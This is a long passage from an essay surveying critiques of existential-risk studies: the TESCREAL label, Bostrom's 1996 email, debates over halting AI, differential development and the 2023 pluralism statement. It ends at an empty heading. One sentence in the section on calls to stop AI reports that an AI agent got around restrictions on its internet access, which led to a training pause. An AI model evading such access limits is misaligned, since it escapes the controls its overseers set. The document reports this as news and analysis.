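Gebru and Torres say that such attitudes survived along with the ideas. Their best-known evidence is an email that Bostrom, then a student in London, sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996 during a discussion about offensive ways of speaking. According to The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email*, he wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and that he thought this was true. Cherwell quotes him as going on to say he had begun to realise that most people would hear the sentence as hatred, which he spelled out with a racial slur. Other messages on the list that year ranked races by intelligence, according to Globaia's digest of the paper. Some members worried that the media would call them neo-Nazis.

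Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive. He called it disgusting in *Apology for an Old Email* and denied that it represented his views "then or now". He wrote that he did not support eugenics as commonly understood, but favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening and some enhancements. On whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, he said only that it was not his area and that he would leave the debate to others.

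That last answer also drew criticism inside effective altruism. A member wrote in *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Bostrom sounded as if he might still hold the old view to some degree and seemed to be doing damage control. Oxford investigated and said it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, according to the extract from its findings that Bostrom published, dated August 2023.

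The email proves that a founder of the field expressed a racist belief in his early twenties, but not that the belief shaped his later work. Critics who argue that it did usually point to "dysgenic pressures", a phrase that Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* also connects with the charge of eugenics. Bostrom used the phrase in his 2002 paper for the possibility that humanity might become less intelligent because intellectually accomplished people have fewer children, a worry that comes straight from first-wave eugenics. He listed the danger but largely dismissed it, arguing that IQ scores had risen for a century and that human genes change far too slowly for the matter to become important before technology overtakes it.

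A scoring system gives better evidence of a surviving attitude. Cremer reported in 2023 that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a measure of people's expected usefulness called PELTIV. In her account, someone with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only people above 120 could gain any. Work on poverty or climate change scored low, and work on AI scored highest. The Centre may never have used the score to choose anyone, but testing a measure of people's value that depended on IQ is close to what first-wave eugenicists did.

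### When origins count as evidence

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*. Francis Galton, a eugenicist, introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, developed it. Medical researchers still use correlation, and nobody thinks a vaccine trial is less reliable because of who developed the idea.

A belief's origin is fair evidence when people accept the belief on trust, because readers then need to know who is asking for that trust and what they might have wanted to be true. Its origin also matters when the belief still depends on an old assumption. The PELTIV score fails as a measure of people's worth if IQ is a bad measure of worth, so the history of using IQ to rank people is directly relevant to it. Bostrom's calculation that a tiny cut in extinction risk is worth a hundred million lives does not use IQ. Critics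 can dispute its estimate of the future population or its use of expected value, but neither objection is stronger if Huxley ran a eugenics society.

In *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, Torres goes well beyond intellectual ancestry and predicts that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, the result would be more or less what the old eugenicists wanted, with less liberty and more entrenched white supremacy. This prediction needs a mechanism. Genetic selection for intelligence might have such effects if only the rich could afford it, but it is hard to see how a search for asteroids would.

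The Forum post *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology* uses the same genealogical method against the critics, tracing their remarks about millenarian religion to theological and political disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. The genealogy may be right, but it is no more a reason to reject the critics' conclusions than a link to Galton is a reason to reject longtermism.

### Shared circles and shared hopes

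The evidence for social overlap is by far the strongest part of the case. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was an active Extropian in the 1990s. Tallinn, who helped found the Cambridge centre, gave money to the Rationalists. Writers who do not object to these movements also group them. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), for example, treats transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism together as sources of concern for the welfare of artificial minds.

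That history also complicates the charge of discrimination. The transhumanists' 1998 declaration supported the well-being of all sentience, including animals and artificial minds. In a later survey of the association's members, 70 per cent favoured human rights for robots that think and feel like people and pose no threat to them. People who hold these views can still be prejudiced against other people.

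Some of the overlap is less well supported. Jaiswal says the paper credits current and former billionaires, including Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen, with contributing tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. Manifund estimates that grants for AI safety came to about $566 million in 2025, so the larger figure probably includes pledges or commercial investment in AI. Modern cosmism is barely a movement and rests mainly on Goertzel. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, despite supposedly being close to them.

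Sharing offices does not prove that people share beliefs, so that requires separate evidence. Scholars had noticed a common pattern well before the TESCREAL acronym. An essay from the Social Science Research Council cites Robert Geraci, who in 2008 compared the futures imagined by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil with religious visions of the apocalypse. In both, upheaval comes before paradise. Gebru and Torres find the same pairing in claims that AGI will either solve all our problems or kill us.

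Ozy Brennan grants part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the best-known reply to the label, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan names several premises that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share: human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, AI will do much to determine it, and minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. Readers who don't know these premises will be confused by either man's work, and Brennan thinks the label can help them.

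### Opponents in the same bundle

Yudkowsky and Andreessen draw opposite conclusions from those premises. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people learn much more about controlling it, and wants to halt research indefinitely. Andreessen thinks delay will cost the lives of people whom AI could have saved. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who accepts one part of the bundle as accepting the rest, whereas an effective altruist may fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman.

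James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had made a harsher objection in June 2023, calling the label a left-wing conspiracy theory that joins philosophies with incompatible principles. Hughes's own views illustrate this incompatibility. He directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and is a committed transhumanist, but he has long argued that governments should regulate enhancements and make them available to everyone, neither of which an Extropian would want. Hughes and Sennesh made their case again in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), which also considered what a futurism without the limits of the "bourgeois" kind might look like.

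Torres replied to the point about opponents at the Truthdig event, saying that the two camps share a vision in which people become digital, live forever and settle space, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) also notes that Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while, though he may have been joking.

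The reply works for explaining where these people's ideas come from, but it is much less useful for predicting what they will do. Brennan compares the bundle to "liberal democracy", a term that would help a medieval peasant see what Republicans and Democrats have in common. The peasant could not use the term to predict how a senator will vote on abortion, and a government cannot tell from the label "TESCREAList" whether an adviser wants to stop AI or speed it up.

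They also disagree about thought experiments. Torres often cites one in which Yudkowsky asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginable number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky answered that the specks are worse. Brennan replies that analytic moral philosophy is full of repugnant cases, and that nobody can actually put dust in that many people's eyes.

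Bankman-Fried is an awkward case for this defence. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, and he was willing to take it repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent, but the chance of surviving ten rounds is about one in 840. He was already running FTX with a similar appetite for risk. Effective altruists condemned his fraud, as Brennan says, and one man's crimes cannot establish how the rest behave. But they do show that somebody with billions of dollars may act on such reasoning.

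The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the label highly polemical and complained that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied in a May 2026 Religion News Service article that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder. This does not answer Lazar's second point, since a history of AI that left out military funding or the online advertising market would be incomplete whatever its tone.

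### Do these ideas drive the race to build AGI?

Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI do not hold these views, but still say that the ideologies drive the race to build it. To support this, they draw on leading figures' writings, journalists' reports about money and organisations, and historical studies of eugenics and transhumanism.

Such sources can show much about how the companies began. Goertzel helped popularise the term AGI in a 2007 book and hoped to build "transhuman" minds. Shane Legg, who suggested the term to him, later co-founded DeepMind. Its founders met Thiel, an early investor, through Yudkowsky's Singularity Summit. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who wants such companies to stop, had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

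The claim about the race today is harder to support because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. A company that cared only about profit would also want a system that could do most office work. Meta spent billions on advanced AI while Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, ridiculed fears of extinction. The Chinese company DeepSeek also aims for AGI and has no known ties to LessWrong or Oxford. Most likely, people from these circles started early and persuaded others to take the goal seriously, and ordinary commercial and national rivalry now accounts for most of the race's scale.

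*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, points out that longtermism too can either motivate criticism of AGI as an existential risk or support the claim that AGI is necessary for humanity's long-term future. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The paper's practical advice does not depend on whether the TESCREAL label fits. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers cannot design proper safety tests for a system meant to do anything, because nobody can say what it should and should not be used for. A hospital can test a program that reads chest X-rays against scans with known diagnoses, but it has no comparable set of cases for a machine that also gives legal advice and writes software. They recommend building systems with a definite purpose, and a transhumanist could agree without taking a view on any link between transhumanism and eugenics.

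### The label applied to five researchers

If the label describes existential-risk studies, it should fit the field's researchers. The table compares the label with the best-known published views of Bostrom, Ord, Rees, Thorstad and Kemp. "Partly" means someone accepts a weaker version or has serious reservations, and "unclear" means they have taken no settled public position. The classification is rough, and others might rate some entries one step differently.

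| Position | Bostrom | Ord | Rees | Thorstad | Kemp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is good to enhance people beyond present human limits | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly |
| Free markets, not governments, should guide technology | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Self-improving AI will probably far surpass people | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Posthuman minds should spread through the universe | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
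| The Rationalist community is a good guide | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Effective altruism is right about how to do good | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
| Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Bostrom comes closest to fitting the whole bundle. But even he no longer fits the Extropian part, because he thinks the world may need strong global governance and constant surveillance, which is incompatible with leaving technology to the market. Ord co-founded the effective altruist group Giving What We Can. In 2006 he and Bostrom proposed the "reversal test", under which people who think greater intelligence would be bad, but who would not welcome lower intelligence either, should explain why the present level is best.

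Rees shares much less of the TESCREAL outlook. In *On the Future* (2018) he hoped regulators would restrain human enhancement on Earth, but wished pioneers on Mars good luck in altering their descendants. He called it a dangerous delusion to think emigrating into space would solve Earth's problems. When enthusiasts for freezing the dead called him a "deathist", he said he would rather be buried in an English churchyard than frozen in California.

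Thorstad has argued against the singularity hypothesis, partly on the grounds that good ideas become harder to find, so a self-improving AI would meet diminishing returns. He grants that longtermists are right about some decisions, but not many. Kemp accepts parts of longtermism and transhumanism but objects to the field's reliance on them.

Two of the five are critics of the field's founding ideas, so this sample can't be used to judge how common those ideas are. Gebru and Torres also never said that every researcher holds all seven ideologies. But the digest of their paper lists the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk among longtermism's organisations. A reader who inferred individual views from that list would be badly wrong about Kemp, who worked at the centre, and partly wrong about Rees, who helped to found it.

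No one appears to have surveyed existential-risk researchers on the seven positions. The nearest evidence is a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field. Some 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic term in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circles for the idea that machines with very different goals would all seek things like money and survival. At least 57 per cent therefore shared the concern without knowing the term. They may have picked up the concern from those circles indirectly, but people evidently worry about catastrophe without having joined any of the seven movements.

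### Becker and later uses of the label

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, covers much the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025) but focuses more on whether the futures they imagine are possible. He points out that Mars has no breathable air, its soil is toxic, and radiation reaches its surface. He also argues that growth cannot continue forever. If the world's energy use, now about 20 trillion watts, rose by 3 per cent a year, in about 300 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in roughly 1,000 years it would exceed the Sun's entire output.

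This objection avoids the genetic fallacy because it concerns what people believe rather than who their intellectual ancestors were. It is strong against the Extropian idea of growth without limits. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose estimate of 10⁵² future lives is based on a fixed supply of stars, and it doesn't apply to someone who only wants to prevent an engineered plague.

Academic writers have since used the label in different ways. A University of Fribourg series uses it to ask who decides which human improvements are desirable and who will enjoy them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) connects Goertzel's manifesto with longtermism and places Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among "cyberlibertarians". Hinton has repeatedly called for governments to regulate AI companies, so this is the sort of grouping that Brennan objects to. *Making AI Inevitable*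 (2025) also looks for what the experts share despite their public quarrels, but it makes the narrower claim that these "transformationalists" believe AGI is on the horizon and demands urgent attention, which a critic can check against what each of them has written.

The most ambitious recent use of the label is in *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro cite Gebru and Torres to argue that this omission stems from the safety community's intellectual roots.

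The gap is real, but it is partly a result of their method. They assigned each paper to a single class by its main focus, and defined discrimination as ethics and loss of control as safety. A study of racist chatbots would therefore usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it.

Their figures also suggest that the neglect extends far beyond AI safety. Of the 254 papers they found that focused on race, 55 per cent appeared at three ethics conferences. The other 114 or so were among 67,582 papers at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences, or about one in 600. Most of those 67,582 papers have nothing to do with preventing extinction, so descent from transhumanism cannot be the main reason so few of them deal with race.

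## Developing technology or restraining it, from 2020

Gebru and Torres want engineers to build AI for specific purposes and stop pursuing AGI. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord was at least as worried about advanced AI. He put its chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten, higher than that of all other dangers combined. Yet Cremer and Kemp point out that he recommended research into making AGI safe and did not ask anyone to delay or stop building it.

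They think this is typical of the field's founding approach, which attributes nearly all the risk to new technology but seldom considers stopping it. They suspect that hope is part of the reason. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risk would be "nil". That follows from his definition, which counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher inside the field, made much the same complaint a year after they did. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), she observed that people who feared advanced AI had given little thought to not building it. Many of them thought restraint would fail, even if they might have liked it to work.

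### Will people build everything they can?

The best-known form of this pessimism is the "technological completion conjecture" in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom argues that even if funders neglect one line of research, general advances in instruments and knowledge will in time make it so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. For example, Charles Babbage began designing calculating machines in the 1820s, and engineers completed most of one in 1991.

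The conjecture could be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult to achieve even with endless effort, or if people never developed a technology within their reach. Bostrom wrote that one can recognise technology's importance to society without accepting any strong form of *technological determinism*, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society accordingly. On his account, someone could still hold that the Industrial Revolution might have happened elsewhere, at another time or not at all, and people need not use every capability they acquire.

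In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), Kim Hecker objected that, under the conjecture, humanity must either stop all technological development or end up with every technology, and cannot reject one invention while continuing with the rest. Hecker concluded that the field treats technology as humanity's destiny. The objection is fair if the conjecture is taken literally, but Bostrom invited readers who found the general idea plausible to look for exceptions.

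The conjecture also does not specify when a technology will be developed. If governments banned a weapon for 300 years and somebody then built it, the conjecture would still be true, and the ban would have protected ten generations. The conjecture is therefore no reason to think a moratorium is pointless.

The argument that Cremer and Kemp call "military-economic adaptationism" is more worrying for people living now. A state that refuses a powerful weapon may lose a war to one that accepts it, and a company that refuses a cheaper process may go bankrupt. Over time, most of the remaining states and companies are those that adopted the new technology, whether or not anyone wanted that outcome.

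Cremer and Kemp answer that history is less orderly than this. People used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before finding practical uses for them. In the early Industrial Revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired engines, but factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in towns full of people desperate for work. That example fits the argument they are answering better than they suggest, since the owners chose what paid best.

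Belief in an unstoppable race can also help create one. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that such beliefs matter when influential people hold them, even if technology does not drive history. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared Germany would get one first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around then because he no longer saw a reason for it.

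### The record of restraint

Cremer and Kemp's main example of successful restraint is weather warfare. During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply lines. In 1976 the United Nations adopted a convention against hostile environmental modification, which Cremer and Kemp believe curtailed further research.

Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, gives a less encouraging account in *Differential Technology Development*. He notes that weather modification was limited and unreliable, and that nobody has made it militarily useful since. States may therefore have given up very little. The convention also bans only military or other hostile use, and several countries still seed clouds to bring rain to farms.

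Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on boring apocalypses, warns against dismissing such cases too quickly. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people remember only the weapons that states built, and when they hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked. His examples include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb that Edward Teller planned but nobody built, with 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments also dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

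These cases show that governments can forgo weapons that would be militarily useful, but some are stronger evidence against the completion conjecture than others. When a country abandons its nuclear programme, war becomes less dangerous, but the bomb still exists. A 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons is closer to what the field would need, since governments banned them before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg notes, however, that armies have still developed weapons that dazzle people temporarily.

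His survey suggests that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and a single body can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when small groups can work cheaply in private, the rewards are high, and many parties are involved. By these standards, the most advanced AI is a mixed case. Developers train it in huge data centres that inspectors could find, but many companies and governments want it, and anyone can copy a finished model once a company publishes it.

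Cremer and Kemp noticed that the field's researchers were more willing to discuss stopping dangerous biology than stopping AI. They suggested that bans on biological work might be easier to achieve, though they had seen no convincing argument for this. Their other explanation was that researchers might want AI more, since it is central to the techno-utopian vision and *gain-of-function* experiments, which give germs new abilities such as spreading more easily, are not.

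Sandberg's conditions lend some support to the feasibility explanation. From 2014 to 2017 the United States government paused its funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and two other viruses. It could act quickly because it was paying for the research, whereas private investors pay for most advanced AI. But the two explanations are compatible, because someone who hopes that AI will cure ageing has a reason to accept weak arguments that nobody can stop AI. Comparing researchers who want a posthuman future with equally worried ones who do not could help to separate hope from judgement, but nobody appears to have done so.

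### Changing the order of inventions

The field's usual alternative to a ban is *differential technological development*, speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in 2002, reasoning that people probably could not prevent a technology with great commercial potential but might affect when it arrived. Sandberg uses vaccines to show why timing matters. If people had invented them before crossing the oceans, many of the epidemics that devastated the Americas might never have happened.

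In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues tried to turn the principle into advice for governments and research funders. Protective technologies can make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it or replace it. For example, carbon capture makes a coal power station less harmful, while a solar farm replaces it. Sandbrink and his colleagues also wrote that delaying or halting technologies that increase risk may be beneficial, so the principle can include bans. Sandberg nevertheless thinks speeding up protective technologies deserves more attention.

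Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could know, decades before an invention exists, whether it will be dangerous. They also doubt that governments could fine-tune the speed of many connected technologies more easily than ban one. Sandbrink and colleagues reply that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Speeding up a protective technology has a clear advantage over a ban because it needs no worldwide agreement. A single foundation can pay for a better face mask, but a ban on engineering viruses fails if one capable laboratory ignores it. Slowing down dangerous technologies, the other half of the principle, lacks this advantage.

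The right order for developing technologies can be uncertain, as AI shows. Hecker reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 for developing friendly superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help control nanotechnology but not the reverse. On that reasoning, AI was the protective technology. Safety research can also have unintended effects. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned about safety, published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into the race to develop AI.

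### A smaller economy or a faster one

Supporters of *degrowth* propose a much broader restraint. The anthropologist Jason Hickel and the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis want rich countries to make planned cuts to their energy and material use while improving people's lives. In *Is Green Growth Possible?* (2020), they found no evidence that the world economy could keep growing while using fewer resources. They also thought it very unlikely that emissions could fall fast enough in a growing economy to keep warming below 2°C.

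Degrowth is compatible with technology. Hickel would expand clean energy and public health care while shrinking industries such as advertising and arms. Kallis argues that societies should choose limits because they want to live well within them, not only because nature imposes them. On that view, an economy that stays small for thousands of years need not be a wasted future.

Degrowth, however, is poorly suited to preventing extinction from the dangers that worry the field most. Rich countries could halve their use of steel and cement and still leave every virus laboratory open, and they could ban the most dangerous experiments while their economies grew. The case for degrowth is stronger as a response to climate change and damage to ecosystems, where the scale of production is a large part of the problem.

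The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely. Many writers on existential risk hope instead that settlements on other planets would save humanity if the Earth became uninhabitable. Deudney points out that the rockets that carried people into orbit grew out of the same programmes as nuclear missiles, and that spacefarers who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. Colonies might become hostile states, and their inhabitants might eventually become different species with little loyalty to one another. He would keep satellites and scientific missions but give up large-scale settlement.

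Deudney's argument about missiles rests on history, while wars between planets are speculative. But the hope that space settlements would make humanity safe is equally speculative, and he is right to ask its supporters to consider the dangers too.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell reach nearly the opposite conclusion to supporters of degrowth. They build on Aschenbrenner's earlier model, in which richer societies spend more on safety. They argue that faster technological progress may raise risk in the short run but usually lowers total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage.

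Suppose that continued development carries a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction each year for 50 years, followed by complete safety. The chance of surviving is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent, and it falls no further. If humanity stops developing technology instead, the risk is only 0.1 per cent a year but lasts for ever. The chance of surviving is then about 90 per cent after a century, but it falls to 78 per cent after about 250 years, and the standstill is safer only until that point.

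This invented example depends heavily on its assumptions:

| Assumption | Years until the standstill becomes worse |
|---|---|
| As above | 250 |
| The dangerous period lasts 200 years | 1,000 |
| A risk of 0.05% a year remains after the dangerous period | 450 |
| A risk of 0.1% a year remains after the dangerous period | Never |
| The standstill has a risk of only 0.0001% a year | 250,000 |

The last row uses Ord's estimate of natural risk, one in ten thousand per century. A technological standstill would reduce risk to that level only if people also dismantled their nuclear weapons and closed their most dangerous laboratories, since stopping new inventions does not remove the old ones. Cremer and Kemp say they have seen no convincing analysis showing that humanity could not protect itself with existing technologies and better use of its resources, though nobody has shown that it could.

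The benefit of speed depends on what causes the danger. If each year of the dangerous period is equally risky, developing technology twice as fast cuts the period from 50 years to 25 and raises survival from 78 to 88 per cent. But if the danger comes from the inventions themselves, as in Bostrom's image of drawing balls from an urn, moving twice as fast means drawing twice as many balls a year. The annual risk then rises to about 1 per cent, and survival stays at 78 per cent. Survival would be lower still if haste also made people careless. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that such risks, and policy failures, can reverse their result.

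### Calls to stop AI

In March 2023, a little over a year after "Democratising Risk" appeared, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. If the companies refused, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Tallinn and Musk, who founded his own AI company that year. No major laboratory paused its work.

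In October 2025 the institute published a stronger statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. More than 100,000 people signed it. Governments would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The requirement for public support is close to Cremer and Kemp's demand that ordinary citizens approve the risks they will have to bear.

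The criticism that the field seldom recommends stopping AI was therefore fair in 2021 but is now out of date as a general description. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a more likely cause of this change than the critics, because it made rapid progress obvious to people who had never read about existential risk. The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigning organisation, and many people who signed its appeals do not study existential risk.

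By 2026 some of the companies were also talking about restraint. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to using such evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

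A company can evidently pause when its own systems alarm it, but that does not show that rivals could agree to stop together, or that any of them would give up the technology for good. Amodei is hopeful about advanced AI, and suggested in a 2024 essay that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within a decade.

Most longtermists who favour restraint likewise want a delay. Maas observes that they have generally thought people should eventually build advanced AI, because it could bring great wealth and help control other dangers. He adds that even a longtermist might want to give it up permanently if making it safe were astronomically unlikely. Bostrom told the website UnHerd in 2023 that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI.

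In the invented example, a delay can make sense. If humanity pauses for 20 years at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and researchers use the time to cut the risk over the following 50 years from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of survival rises from 78 to 84 per cent. If they learn nothing, it falls to 76 per cent. The pause is worthwhile if it brings the later risk below about 0.46 per cent a year, which would take only modest progress on safety.

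Others want a limit that would remain whatever safety research achieved. Deudney would give up the large-scale settlement of space, which Bostrom's calculations of astronomical value depend on. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building controllable tools instead. A supporter of this proposal might think the machines are dangerous, or might want people to keep running the world even if safe machines could run it better.

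Those motives lead to the same policy as long as nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. If scientists one day agreed that they could control one, a transhumanist who had signed the 2025 statement to gain time would want to lift the ban, while a signatory who wanted humans to remain in charge would want to keep it.

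## The field's turn towards pluralism, from 2022

Since 2022, a growing number of researchers in the field have argued for *pluralism*, the deliberate inclusion of several definitions, methods, disciplines and value systems in one field. They say researchers should normally work together even when their reasons differ. For example, a transhumanist and someone who wants people to keep running the world can oppose the same machine.

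### Three waves

SJ Beard, a philosopher at the Cambridge centre, and Torres had already described the field as a mixture of traditions. They first published their history in 2020, a year before Torres's attacks on longtermism. In the reprinted version, Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the field's work into three "waves":

| Wave | Values | What counts as existential | Typical methods |
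|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist, from 2002 | Transhumanism and total utilitarianism | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's potential | Tracing each hazard from cause to catastrophe; anthropic reasoning |
| Effective altruist, from about 2009 | Longtermism | Loss of a large share of the future's expected value | Expected value, subjective probabilities, expert surveys |
| Systemic, in recent years | Several ethical views | No single definition | Studying vulnerability, exposure and feedback between systems |

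*Anthropic reasoning* draws conclusions from one's own place in the world. In the "doomsday argument", which John Leslie defended at length, a person reasons as if drawn at random from all the humans who will ever live. If 100 billion people have been born so far and there will be 200 billion in all, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two. If there will be 100 trillion, it is one in a thousand. Being among the first 100 billion therefore favours the shorter future by 500 to 1, and someone who was 99 per cent sure of the longer one should lower that to about 17 per cent. The argument uses no evidence about particular threats, such as viruses or volcanoes. Beard and Torres report that many in the field accept such arguments, while outsiders are generally sceptical.

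Effective altruists brought a different way of choosing what to study. They ask how important a problem is, how neglected it is, and how much extra work would help. Someone who thought another catastrophe was more likely could still choose AI safety on this basis, because few people were working on it.

Beard and Torres cite a 2014 paper by Seth Baum and the earth scientist Itsuki Handoh as an early example of the systemic wave. Baum and Handoh combined the planetary boundaries with the idea of resilience, and asked how far the Earth's systems could change before humanity might fail to adapt.

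That paper appeared six years before *The Precipice*, the best-known book of the effective altruist wave, so the waves are not really successive periods. Beard and Torres accept that the waves did not replace one another and that many scholars moved between them. They also thought in 2020 that a large share of the field's scholars, perhaps a significant majority, were longtermist effective altruists. Their account is more convincing as a description of three traditions that exist side by side. It also comes partly from the Cambridge centre and presents that centre's approach as the newest. Beard (2023) acknowledges in *Afterword* that others tell the history differently.

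In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, Sundaram, Maas and their colleague Beard (2022) wrote that the field had reached a crossroads, because the risks were becoming more urgent just as it gained a chance to influence world policy. They wanted researchers to reconsider how they define themselves as a community, a science and a project for change. They also discussed the drawbacks of concentrating the field in a few institutions.

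### The statement of 2023

The Oxford and Cambridge centres held a four-day workshop on pluralism in May 2023. In August, 18 attendees, including Beard, Maas, Thorstad and Sandberg, signed a declaration, which its main author republished online the next day as *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, 2023). Only workshop attendees signed, so the absence of Bostrom, Ord and Kemp does not show that they disagreed with it.

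The signatories said the field was not yet pluralistic enough and promised to help change that. They acknowledged disagreeing about strong longtermism, the value of probability forecasts, and whether unknown climate feedbacks count as evidence of existential risk. They gave four reasons for keeping such disagreements within one field.

The first reason for pluralism is uncertainty. With so little evidence, researchers can reasonably start from different assumptions, and the field should spread its effort across several approaches. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches, only one of which is sound. If all ten work on the sound one, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding a way to prevent a disaster, and if only five do, the chance is 70 per cent. When nobody knows which approach is sound, putting everyone on one of them succeeds 45 per cent of the time, and splitting the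 group succeeds 70 per cent of the time. But if the researchers are 90 per cent sure which is sound, putting everyone on it succeeds 81 per cent of the time. In this example, splitting the group is better only if they are less than about 78 per cent sure. A funder who is convinced that AI is the main danger will therefore find this reason weak.

The signatories also argued that disagreement can produce ideas that no participant would have reached alone, and that reducing risk is partly political and needs broad coalitions. They hoped for "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people support the same measure without agreeing on why. Their last reason was moral uncertainty. Different ethical theories might eventually converge or might always conflict, and since none of the signatories could be certain which, they wanted to hear from people with different ethical views.

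The signatories accepted that pluralism would take time and money, cause more conflict, and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities. Those with the most influence would also have to give up some of it. A few funders then held the power to support different approaches, and the signatories wanted the community to share that power.

Nine of the 18 signatories listed a British university as their affiliation, and only Mónica Ulloa Ruiz worked for an organisation focused on the Spanish-speaking world. This supports their complaint that global inequality keeps many people out of the field, but it also shows that their own workshop was far from solving the problem.

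### Objections and answers

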